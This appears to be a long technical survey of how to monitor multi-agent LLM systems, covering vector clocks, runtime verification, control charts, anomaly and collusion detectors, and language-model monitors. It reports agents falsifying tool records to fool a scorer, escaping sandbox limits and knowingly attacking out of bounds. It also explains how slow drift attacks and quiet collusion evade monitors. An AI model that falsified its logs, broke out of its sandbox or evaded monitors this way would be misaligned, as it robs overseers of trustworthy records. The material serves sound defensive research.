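| 1. A sends the payment to B | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2. B receives it | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3. B sends its approval to C | (1, 2, 0) |
| 4. A changes the amount | (2, 0, 0) |
| 5. C receives the approval | (1, 2, 1) |
| 6. C executes the payment | (1, 2, 2) |
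| 7. A sends C a notice of the change | (3, 0, 0) |
| 8. C receives the notice | (3, 2, 3) |

One event comes before another exactly when none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. B's approval, (1, 2, 0), therefore comes before the payment, (1, 2, 2). A's change, (2, 0, 0), has a larger first counter than the payment but smaller second and third counters, so neither comes before the other and the two are concurrent. C therefore could not have learned of the change from the messages it received before paying.

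The approval and the change are also concurrent, so a combined log could list them in either order, and the payment rule's verdict depends on that order. If the log lists the approval, then the change, then the payment, the monitor reports a violation. If it lists the change first, the monitor reports nothing, even though B approved the old amount. Version numbers avoid this problem because the monitor can check that C paid the version B approved.

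Vector clocks attached only to messages miss any influence that passes through shared files or memory. If A changes the amount in a shared file and C then reads it, the change influences the payment, but these clocks would make the change and the payment look concurrent. In the arithmetic experiment, they would have made every agent look independent of the others. An engineer can fix this by storing the writer's clock with each file or memory item and merging it into the reader's clock, as for a message.

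Causal order also shows only that one event could have influenced another. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, requests often reached an agent's inbox but did not enter its working text before it acted. It is therefore better to record a message to a language-model agent as "received" when it enters the agent's working text.

### A merge that depends on what the committer knows

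*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses causal order to define rules about what an agent can know when it makes a decision. In the main example, a test runner and a security agent review a program change at the same time, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. Either reviewer may send an update after its first report, for example if a later test fails.

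The committer may merge only if the latest test result visible to it is a pass for the version it is about to merge. The condition for the tests is

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

"Candidate" is the version under review, and "@TestRunner" means "at the test runner's latest event visible to the committer". The first half requires that both agents are dealing with the same version. The second half requires that the tests have passed and that, since then, the test runner has neither recorded a failure nor started a new review. The committer applies the same kind of condition to the security agent.

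When the test runner starts on a new version, it records the version and the status "pending" in a single step. Without this step, a pass for version 6 could count towards version 7.

Every agent has its own monitor, which keeps a vector clock and a table with one row for each agent. A row contains the truth value of each part of the rule at that agent's latest known event, plus any values that the rule compares, such as the version. The monitors exchange this information by attaching it to the agents' ordinary messages:

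1. When a message arrives, the monitor compares clocks. If the sender has more recent information about some agent, the monitor copies that agent's row from the message.
2. It updates its own clock.
3. It works out each part of the rule at the new event and stores the results in its own agent's row.
4. When its agent sends a message, it attaches the clock and the whole table.

Suppose the test runner's first event starts a review of version 7, the second records a pass and the third sends the result. When the result arrives, the committer's counter for the test runner rises to 3, and the row shows version 7 with the pass condition true. By the time a proposal to merge version 7 arrives, the test runner has recorded a failure (event 4) and sent a report of it (event 5), but the report is still in transit. The committer's counter is still 3 and the condition is still true, so the committer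 merges version 7. The report arrives after the merge, and only then does the counter rise to 5 and the condition become false.

A central monitor that sorted events by sending time would place the failure before the merge and block it. Bollig accepts the merge because the rule concerns what the committer could know. This judges the committer reasonably, but it does not keep the faulty version out of the program. If a bad merge would do serious harm, the committer could request the test runner's current status and wait for the answer, which would include every failure recorded before the test runner sent it. Unless the test runner had finished all its tests, it could still find a failure too late to stop the merge.

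Bollig proved that the monitor's answer agrees with the formal definition of the rule for every possible run and every order in which messages arrive. The main step is to show that each clock counts exactly the events visible to its agent. Two agents may know different amounts about a third, but each knows that agent's history from the beginning up to some point. The longer history therefore contains the shorter one, so keeping the larger counter loses no information. For the same reason, a delayed report cannot overwrite a newer one.

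The program Lean checked this proof, but not the finite tables and executable code of a working monitor. The theorem also takes the agents' recorded states as given. If the test runner records "passed" without running any tests, the monitor will correctly conclude that the condition is true of the recorded states.

The monitor adds little overhead for a small group. With four agents and the full merge rule, it took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. These times exclude encoding and sending the data, but they are much shorter than a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds.

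Larger groups are more of a problem, because every message carries a row for every agent. In a test with a different rule, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents. At that rate, 1,200 agents would add more than 600 kilobytes to each message. Engineers can reduce the extra data by keeping rows only for agents that the rules mention.

Bollig also asked GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent, to write rules of this kind from short descriptions. In all six attempts, the final rule passed every test. In one attempt, the model at first placed the "since" condition so that the monitor would have checked the wrong agent's history, but tests it had written exposed the mistake. This mistake is easy to make because a rule about a group has to specify whose past it concerns.

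### One central monitor or several local ones

A central monitor receives every event and checks the combined trace. It can also calculate totals, such as the 5,000 requests a second that overloaded the shared service. But all the records have to reach it, and it can become a bottleneck in a large system. Local monitors, each responsible for one agent or a few, divide the work but can miss violations that involve several agents.

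*Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) gives an example with four people modelled as agents. Alice and Carol are running experiments for a paper. If the results are good, Alice asks their supervisor, Dave, for a meeting. If not, Carol asks their colleague Bob for one. The protocol allows either request but not both.

Suppose both requests go out and each agent has its own monitor. The monitors for Alice and Dave record a message that the protocol allows, and so do the monitors for Carol and Bob, so no monitor reports a violation. Vector clocks on these messages would not help, because no message connects the two pairs.

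Rules about order can fail in the same way. In a second protocol, Alice must submit the paper to a conference before Carol tells Dave it has been submitted. If Carol messages Dave too early, their monitors have no record of the submission, and Alice's monitor has no record of Carol's message.

The DecAMon algorithm searches a protocol for such "critical points". These are pairs of events that have no agent in common, where the protocol either allows only one of the two or requires one to follow the other. For each pair, the algorithm assigns one agent from each event to the same monitor. In the meeting example, it can group Alice with Carol, Alice with Bob, Dave with Carol, or Dave with Bob. The remaining two agents can keep separate monitors.

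A protocol may have several critical points, so the algorithm merges groups that overlap. If agents 1 and 2 need a common monitor, and so do agents 1 and 3, all three share one. The result is a "monitoring-safe partition", a division of the agents in which the local monitors detect exactly the violations that a central monitor would. Some protocols allow every agent to have its own monitor, but for others the only safe partition puts all the agents in one group, which is equivalent to using a central monitor.

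The same reasoning can guide system design. In the payment example, if A and C act separately, no agent takes part in both A's change and C's payment. If both actions must go through one payment server, a monitor on that server records both and can check their order.

The guarantee covers only violations of the written protocol, not behaviour that the protocol leaves out. It also depends on what counts as an event. The meeting example treats a message as one event that involves both sender and receiver. If messages can be delayed, an engineer may need to treat sending and receiving as separate events, each involving only one agent. Then even a message and its receipt form a critical point, and the groups become larger. A monitor for Alice and Carol also needs a reliable way to order their events if the two work on different machines.

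### When records are false or incomplete

All these methods assume that the records are accurate. METR found clear signs of altered tool records, which did not match what the agent had run, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined from the July incident (about 7%). All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were still visible in the transcripts. METR's automated search missed some cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. METR also could not rule out alterations too subtle to find.

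OpenAI also found that models had tried to alter their records, but it says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two statements are compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received. But METR guessed that a model grading these tasks would have read transcripts like those METR received, which makes the statements harder to reconcile. METR published its report before seeing OpenAI's, so it could not respond to the claim. The two organisations agree about the motive. METR found only attempts to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

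A log entry can be false when it is recorded, or someone can change it later. METR found no agent that had succeeded in editing its transcript after the fact. Engineers can make later edits detectable by storing in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which will no longer match if the previous entry is changed. This method can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

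To catch false entries, an investigator needs a second record from a source the agent does not control. If a transcript shows one command and the operating system recorded another, at least one record is wrong. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel in which their monitor runs, but according to OpenAI, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox in July. A sensor inside that machine might not have been safe, so it is better to send records immediately to a separate system that agents cannot reach. OpenAI is now adding sensors on host machines and several independent ways to detect attempts to get round its network restrictions.

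Gaps in the records are more common than false entries. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' containers had wiped it. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Operators could routinely run the same check on any two records of the same events.

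A gap in the log can cause the monitor to raise a false alarm if the missing event is an approval, or to miss a violation if it is a change to the payment. Vector clocks reveal some gaps. If B's own counter jumps from 4 to 6 in the log, an event is missing, and the monitor should treat any verdict that might depend on that event as uncertain.

### Agents with different owners

The problem is harder when no single operator can install monitors or read all the logs. Suppose a buyer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent, and the two companies don't want to show each other their internal records.

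The first difficulty is establishing which agent is on the other side of an interaction. In the A2A protocol, an agent presents an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do. Albayaydh and Zhao report that version 1.0 added signed cards to prevent impersonation. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not which model currently runs the agent or whether the agent will behave as described.

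A2A also defines the format of messages and the states a task can pass through. This helps with monitoring because both companies can log the same task in the same terms. But they still have to agree on what to keep, for how long, and who may read it. The protocol covers only what passes between the two agents, so if the supplier's agent consults three others before it answers, or reads a file that another customer's agent wrote, the buyer's log won't include it. Framework tools can follow a task across several systems, but only if each system passes on the trace identifier.

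Signed messages make disputes easier to settle. If the buyer has an order confirmation with the supplier's signature, the supplier cannot plausibly deny sending it. A missing message is harder to interpret. If the supplier logged a warning as sent but the buyer logged no receipt, the message may have been lost, or one of the logs may be wrong. Signed receipts would settle some of these cases, and a log kept by a third party that both companies trust would settle more.

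Sharing more data improves the checks but reveals more about each company. Bollig's monitor, for example, attaches its information about every agent in the group to each message. If a buyer and a supplier used it together, the supplier could receive information about buyer agents it had never dealt with. Even the counters in a vector clock show how busy each agent has been.

*A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification* (Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, 2015) proposes that monitors share only their verdicts. In its example, drivers must pay before they leave a car park unless they have a disabled person's placard or a parking permit. One monitor scans windscreens and sends "true" to a second monitor, at the exit, if it finds either of these. The second monitor checks whether the driver has paid before leaving. It then decides that the driver has kept the rule if either answer is true, without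 ever learning whether the driver is disabled.

Similarly, the supplier's monitor could check that a person had approved a discount and send the buyer only the answer "true", without the person's name or the internal discussion. Some information still gets out, just as the exit monitor is told that a driver is exempt but not why. The buyer would also have to trust the supplier's monitor, and if the deal later went wrong, a list of verdicts would be little help in reconstructing what had happened.

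## Detecting group behaviour for which no rule was written

Engineers write rules such as the one for payments because they foresee particular mistakes. To detect behaviour that nobody foresaw, a monitor can compare the group's behaviour with a baseline and raise an alarm when the difference is large. The alarm shows only that something is unusual, and whether it is raised depends on what the monitor measures.

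### Who talks to whom

The simplest baseline is a graph of interactions. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first sends the second a message. Engineers can also draw an arrow when one agent reads a file that another wrote, so that the graph includes influence through shared memory. A monitor can then calculate a few measures every hour:

- the number of messages each agent sends and receives
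- the number of new arrows, which join agents that had no contact in the baseline period
- how tightly a set of agents is connected, as the share of possible arrows between them that are in use
- the number of agents that repeat the same unusual phrase, if it does not come from their instructions.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* also suggests tracking new kinds of activity, the average length of interaction chains and the number of agents involved in a single event.

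Suppose 16 agents work in four teams of four. In a normal hour, each agent sends 12 messages to each of its three teammates, or 36 in all. Then one agent from each team starts talking to its counterparts in the other teams. Each of these four agents now sends 6 messages to each teammate and 6 to each counterpart. Each of their teammates sends them 6 messages instead of 12, and sends the other 6 to the rest of the team.

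| Measure, per hour | Baseline | New hour |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by each agent | 36 | 36 |
| Messages received by each agent | 36 | 36 |
| Messages in the whole group | 576 | 576 |
| Messages between teams | 0 | 72 |
| New arrows | 0 | 12 |
| Possible arrows in use among the four agents | 0% | 100% |

A monitor that counts each agent's messages can miss a new cluster of agents that all message one another, but the cluster is visible in a graph of which agents message each other. It may be harmless, for example if the operator has just asked the team leaders to plan the next week's work.

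In a real system, it isn't known in advance which agents to examine, so the monitor has to search for the group. There are 1,820 ways to pick four agents out of 16, and about 86 billion ways to pick four out of 1,200. Some of these sets will look unusual by chance, so the monitor needs a stricter threshold when it searches all of them than when it checks one.

The graph must also cover the channels agents actually use to interact. In the OpenAI incident, a graph of official messages would have been empty, because the agents interacted through the package service.

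### Turning answers into a control chart

A graph of contacts does not show whether agents are changing what they say. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, track this by questioning the agents regularly. Their method has four steps:

1. At each time step, put the same questions to every agent. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers.
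2. Measure the distance between every two sets of answers, including one agent's answers at different times. Then draw a map with one point for each agent at each time, so that the distances on the map match the measured ones as closely as possible.
3. Compare the whole cloud of points at each time with the cloud at every other time, and make a second map from these distances. Each time step is now a single point, and the points form a path that describes the group. In the experiments, each point was just one number.
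4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of this number over a reference period. Raise an alarm if a new reading is more than *k* standard deviations above or below the mean.

The last step is a control chart, which factories have used since the early twentieth century to notice when a machine needs attention. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and *k* = 3, the limits are 4 and 16.

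Some readings fall outside the limits by chance. If readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that one lies more than three standard deviations from the mean is about 0.0027. A monitor that takes one reading a minute would therefore raise about 3.9 false alarms a day (1,440 × 0.0027) even if nothing in the group had changed. Raising the limit *k* from 3 to 5 standard deviations reduces this to about one every three years, but the monitor then misses many moderate changes.

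The calculation assumes that the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the engineer has to estimate them from past readings, false alarms become more common. Helm and colleagues derive a formula that gives about 4.5 false alarms a day when the estimates are based on 200 readings and about 12 when they are based on 20. A separate chart for each of 1,200 agents would produce nearly 4,700 false alarms a day even with perfect estimates, which is a good reason to summarise the group as one path. But the path does not show which agent caused a change.

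### Fixed and moving baselines

Helm and colleagues tested the chart on five agents that answered 50 questions using GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing, as with questions about the weather. Each agent started with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. Agents that stuck to the first answer they learned soon fell to about 20% accuracy, or chance level, on the changing questions. Agents that kept updating their answers did much better, so the group had to keep changing its answers to stay accurate on those questions.

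The researchers calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300, but the healthy group's path then drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated false alarms. When they recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, the limits followed the group and its path stayed mostly inside them.

The moving baseline had a different weakness, in that it was worse at detecting slow changes. The researchers turned one of the five agents into a saboteur whose probability of answering with a planted phrase rose to 75%, starting at step 400. When the rise took 10 steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the plotted path stayed largely within the limits, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level than after the faster attack.

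In the example with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a sudden jump of 8 takes the average reading to 18, well above the limit of 16. If the same rise is spread over 8,000 readings, which takes less than six days at one reading a minute, each reading is on average only 0.001 higher than the last. The mean of the previous 200 readings then lags behind by about 0.1, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. The chance of an alarm at each reading increases only from 0.270% to about 0.273%, although the group ends up as far from where it started as it would after the sudden jump.

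Helm and colleagues also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, with a simple program in place of the language model. In the largest network, when each agent had about 1,000 contacts, 100 saboteurs got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the other agents, yet the chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in matching runs without saboteurs. But when the agents had 50 questions to discuss instead of 500, a single saboteur reached all the other agents, and in networks of 1,000 agents or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its usual level. A simple count of copied phrases would probably have exposed all these attacks, though a cleverer attacker could vary the wording.

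### What Helm and colleagues prove

They first show that a chart with a moving baseline can detect a sudden, lasting shift only for a limited time. Once the window contains only readings from after the shift, alarms return to their usual rate, because adding the same amount to every reading moves the mean by that amount and leaves each reading as far from the mean as before.

The second result is that a slow attack, given enough saboteurs and enough time, can move the group by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close as the attacker likes to the normal false-alarm rate. In the proof, the attacker spreads a fixed expected number of planted answers over more and more windows, so the change within any one window shrinks towards zero.

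They prove that a legitimate change of more than *k* standard deviations will almost always cause a false alarm if the baseline is fixed and the reference period is long enough. They also state that a fixed baseline detects hostile drift, but their proof does not cover this claim. The claim is plausible for large shifts, but an attacker who stays inside the limits could still go unnoticed.

The claim that no monitor of any kind can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every attacker is a conjecture. The proved results depend on strong assumptions. One is that normal readings are independent and always follow the same distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge is not true even of their own simulations. They also assume, rather than derive, how planted answers move the path.

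Operators can still make slow attacks harder. Helm and colleagues suggest adding a CUSUM chart, which accumulates small deviations, because an attacker would then have to evade two different tests. However, a CUSUM chart with a moving baseline can also miss a sufficiently slow change. Operators can also run a fixed and a moving baseline side by side. If only the fixed one raises an alarm, the group has drifted slowly, and a person can decide whether to accept its current behaviour as normal.

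The published version draws both maps using data from the whole run, so it is not yet a live monitor. For live use, engineers would have to build the maps from an initial period and then keep them unchanged, and an attacker already active during that period could distort them.

### LumiMAS

A monitor can learn what agents' normal runs look like instead of questioning the agents. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) describes a system with three layers. The first logs when each agent starts and finishes, and every model call and tool call in between. The second looks for anomalies in this log, and the third uses language models to explain them.

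The second layer uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One autoencoder takes performance data, such as how long each agent ran and how many tokens it used. Another takes embeddings of what the agents wrote. A third combines the compressed versions of both. All three learn only from normal runs, so they should reconstruct a normal run well and an unusual one badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

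The researchers tested LumiMAS on seven applications, including a trip planner and a property adviser, built on two agent platforms. They recorded over 2,000 normal runs of each. Each test set contained 100 normal runs and 100 with a failure. The table gives the main results for the combined detector when the agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| Cause of failure | Failures detected | False alarms in normal runs |
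|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% |
| Hostile instructions in the user's request (three attacks) | 84% | 24% |
| Hostile instructions on a website | 94% | 6% |
| False documents in the agents' database | 61% | 65% |

On average, the detector classified 75.0% of runs correctly and raised false alarms in 26.7% of normal runs. An operator with 1,000 normal runs a day would get about 267 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues report that a language model in the third layer can filter out about 60% of false alarms.

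The attack on the website was easy to detect because it trapped agents in a long series of pointless page visits, which changed the performance data. False documents barely affected those data, and the combined detector did worse than guessing. The autoencoder that used only text did better, detecting 71% of failures with 28% false alarms. Combining two sources of evidence can therefore make a detector worse if one of them is mostly noise.

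The combined detector took 0.057 seconds on average to judge a log, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model. These computing times exclude the time before a failure leaves a visible trace in the log. The detector needs retraining after some changes, such as replacing a tool. The autoencoders learn only from normal runs, but the researchers chose the alarm threshold using examples of failures, which an operator would not have for a completely new kind of failure.

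### Detectors that learn from the graph

LumiMAS analyses a run as a sequence of steps. Other detectors also use the graph of connections between agents. *SentinelAgent* (2025) looks for anomalies in single agents, in the links between them and in whole paths through the graph. Checking paths helps when each message looks acceptable but the chain of messages does not. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives every agent an anomaly score and also scores the individual words that contributed to it.

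*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector without examples of attacks. For each agent, it combines an embedding of the agent's latest response with the average embeddings for its neighbours and for the whole group. During training, it adds random noise to some normal responses and learns to distinguish these from the rest. In use, it gives the highest anomaly scores to the agents that least resemble the others.

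Miao and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Over four network shapes and six sets of attacks, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that learns from labelled attacks, scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the same tests. But when they trained G-Safeguard on one type of attack and tested it on another, its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for BlindGuard. The second comparison is more relevant to behaviour that nobody foresaw.

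These tests always had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard flagged the three with the highest scores. Used this way in a group with no compromised agents, it would still flag three. It also relies on most agents behaving well. Suppose seven out of ten agents go wrong in the same way, and similarity is 1 between agents that behave alike and 0 otherwise. Each of the seven then has an average similarity of 0.7 to the group, and each of the other three only 0.3, so the detector flags the three that behave well. This is a serious weakness for monitoring emergent behaviour, which can involve nearly every agent.

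*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) compared 25 detectors on teams of agents that solved escape-room puzzles. A program with the right answer to every step labelled each of the 17,180 actions as correct or faulty. The best detector had an AUC of 0.88, but it learned from labelled faults and did not use the graph. G-Safeguard scored 0.83 with the same labels. Among detectors trained only on correct actions, one graph-based method reached 0.70 and another only 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Language models asked to find faults without examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

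The results also depended on which model ran the agents. One detector's AUC varied by almost 0.38 between models, so changing the model could make a well-tested monitor unreliable. Poor decisions about which puzzle to attempt next were the hardest faults to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51. Ma and colleagues looked for individual faulty actions, so their results do not show how well the detectors would find a harmful pattern of individually correct actions.

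### Coordination or mere resemblance

Agents with the same model and the same prompt often act alike without any contact. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish this resemblance from coordination by dividing up the information that agents' behaviour gives about an outcome. For two agents there are three kinds:

- Redundant information is available from either agent alone.
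- Unique information is available from only one of them.
- Synergistic information is available only from both together.

Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. One coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so they carry one bit of synergistic information. If the second agent instead copies the first agent's coin, and the outcome is what that coin shows, either agent's coin determines the outcome and the whole bit is redundant. Perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information, so synergy is a sign that agents have different, complementary roles.

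Riedl and Rosas count a group's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the task. This definition is narrower than the one engineers usually use, and it would probably exclude a service overload caused by a thousand identical agents.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested for synergy in a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the size of the group and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to respond differently from one another to settle on it.

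One of the tests uses the score

*S* = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, and I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up.

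A positive score could also arise by chance or from each agent's own habits. Riedl therefore recalculated it on shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's habits but disrupted its timing relative to the others. Because all the agents reacted to the same feedback, Riedl also removed the general trend over time and compared the results with a model of agents that do not coordinate.

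The game had three versions, with 200 groups in each. Agents received either plain instructions, a personality, or a personality plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. The groups in each version, taken together, showed clear evidence of synergy. Sets of three agents also reliably predicted the group's next error, but only in the version with the instruction to think about others. Groups in that version were not significantly more successful. Success was linked to having both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as complementary roles combined with a shared goal.

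The test is less useful for an operator with a single group. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, which is fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence became strong only when Riedl pooled hundreds of groups. A researcher can therefore use the method to compare prompts, but it would be a poor live alarm.

The score can also miss synergy when agents resemble one another. Riedl sorted errors into two categories, so the first term cannot exceed 1 bit. If ten similar agents each provide the same 0.3 bits about the next error, the sum is 3 bits and the score is −2 or lower, even if synergy is present. Measuring each kind of information separately would avoid this, but the number of terms grows so fast that the full calculation is impractical for six or more agents. Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy, and different definitions can give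 different amounts of synergy.

### Detecting collusion

Neither synergy nor redundancy shows whether agents are colluding. A team that divides its work sensibly has synergy. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment, which matched one another's prices to the penny, would show mostly redundancy. So would identical agents that never looked at one another's prices but reacted the same way to the same costs.

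An experiment can sometimes show whether agents coordinate by responding to one another or by reasoning alike. In the arithmetic tasks, agents that had succeeded with a shared store never succeeded when each had a private one, so their earlier success could not have come from reasoning alike. Similarly, an investigator could hide rivals' prices from one seller. If the seller still matched them, shared reasoning would be the more likely explanation. This would not settle whether the high prices were acceptable, because buyers pay the same either way.

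A monitor can also check whose interests the agents' actions serve. *Colosseum* (2026) treats a subgroup as colluding if its members in effect pursue a second goal of their own alongside the whole group's goal, even if they were never told about the second goal and never mention it. This approach needs a reliable measure of what the whole group should have achieved, which is easier to get in a designed test than in an open market.

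If a model's weights are available, engineers can monitor the agents with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) scored each agent with a probe and combined the scores across the group. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which agents secretly signalled to each other about the cards. The best way of combining the scores reached an AUC of at least 0.99 with each of four models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts instead, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the committee discussions.

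The best way of combining scores varied, however. Averaging the scores of ten agents works well if nearly all of them collude, but if only two do, the average dilutes their scores, and the two highest scores matter most. Ten agents can form 1,013 subgroups of two or more, and Rose and colleagues know of no single test that is best for all of them, so an operator who does not know what kind of collusion to expect cannot be sure of picking the best one. The probes also worked only partly when collusion arose without instructions. In one such setting, agents mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 colluding runs, so a monitor that read the transcripts would have had little to find.

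*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) gives a likely reason for the weaker results. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The probe method of Rose and colleagues could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). Another published method flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers.

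Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' text. The refusers' text also contained a note that they had declined, and the probe had mostly learned to detect that note.

Testing a detector too late can also make it look more useful than it is. In these committees, three to eight agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. A trivial rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote, but it could detect nothing before the vote, when an operator could still have stepped in. Reading the discussion helped little, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best text-based detector caught only 5% of attempts when they limited false alarms to 1%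 of honest discussions.

The researchers did find signs of the decision to collude. When agents with identical instructions could choose whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices distinguished those that joined from those that refused, with an AUC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at the same 1% limit. In another test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes identified these agents with an AUC of 0.995, although they may have partly detected other traces of the training.

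Mohsin and Rahman handled subgroups of unknown size by adapting scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to find disease clusters on a map. The method searches for the set of agents whose combined scores are most unusual and can raise an alarm during the discussion. It caught 93% of attempts in the round when the instruction arrived, with false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. But it still relied mostly on detecting who had received the instruction, and the false-alarm rate did not hold when the researchers reworded the prompts.

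## Interpreting an alarm and tracing its cause

When a monitor reports that four agents from different teams have started messaging one another, the operator does not know why. The agents may be planning next week's work, resolving a conflict over a shared file or sharing test answers. Before deciding what to do, the operator has to reconstruct what happened, work out what the agents meant, find the step that caused the behaviour, and judge whether the pattern is harmful, harmless or useful.

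### Rebuilding the episode

The operator can start by following causal order backwards from the alarm, collecting every event that could have influenced it, including messages, tool calls and reads of shared files. For the four agents, this means finding the first message between teams and everything its sender had read before writing it. The operator then works forwards from that message to find which agents acted on it.

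How investigators select records can distort their findings. On its first two visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only 3 of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board at all. The investigators learned only from this larger set that agents had altered some of their tool records. It is therefore safer to select records by whether an agent used the channel than by known signs of trouble.

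Messages between agents can also be hard to understand out of context. METR at first took "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was part of an agent's name. To recover the context, the investigators had a model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, then matched the written messages with the read ones. They could then look up what the writer of a message had been doing and how its readers reacted.

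### Language models as monitors

Operators use language models as monitors because a formal rule cannot determine whether "fine by me once the supplier confirms" is an approval, and no person can read a thousand transcripts that often run to millions of tokens each. They give a model the agents' messages, actions and sometimes written reasoning, and ask, for example, whether one agent is helping another with a task that each should do alone. The model returns a verdict and an explanation. It can recognise paraphrases, and operators do not have to write a formula for every case.

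A model's verdict depends on how the operator words the question. When METR had a model look for agents that were interested in tampering with their transcripts, it flagged at least 20% of agents. Earlier searches with looser criteria flagged about 50%. A formal monitor can also be given the wrong rule, but it applies the same rule every time.

Using a language model is also expensive, especially during a run. Suppose a run has 100 steps of 200 tokens each. A model that reads it once at the end reads 20,000 tokens. A model that rereads the whole history after every step reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,010,000 tokens, about 50 times as many. An operator can save money by running cheap rules and anomaly detectors on everything and calling the language model only when one of them raises an alarm, but the model will then never examine what the rules and detectors miss.

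### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Wang and colleagues treat this reasoning as a separate kind of log content, because prompts, replies and actions alone do not show why an agent chose a step. In the Hugging Face incident, the actions alone would have suggested that agents were stealing answers, and only their reasoning showed that they mainly wanted clues about the scorer. One agent knew an attack was out of bounds but justified it by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

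Written reasoning is useful only as long as agents do not adapt it for an audience. METR searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although many had worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions. This is possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to treat it as something a scorer reads. In August, OpenAI's researchers said they were running dedicated monitors over the incident's transcripts to look for severe deception and had so far found nothing notable.

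The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what frontier models do. Operators can still treat a suspicious passage as good evidence of a problem, but they can rely less and less on reasoning that looks normal as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Twelve searches through 1,300 transcripts

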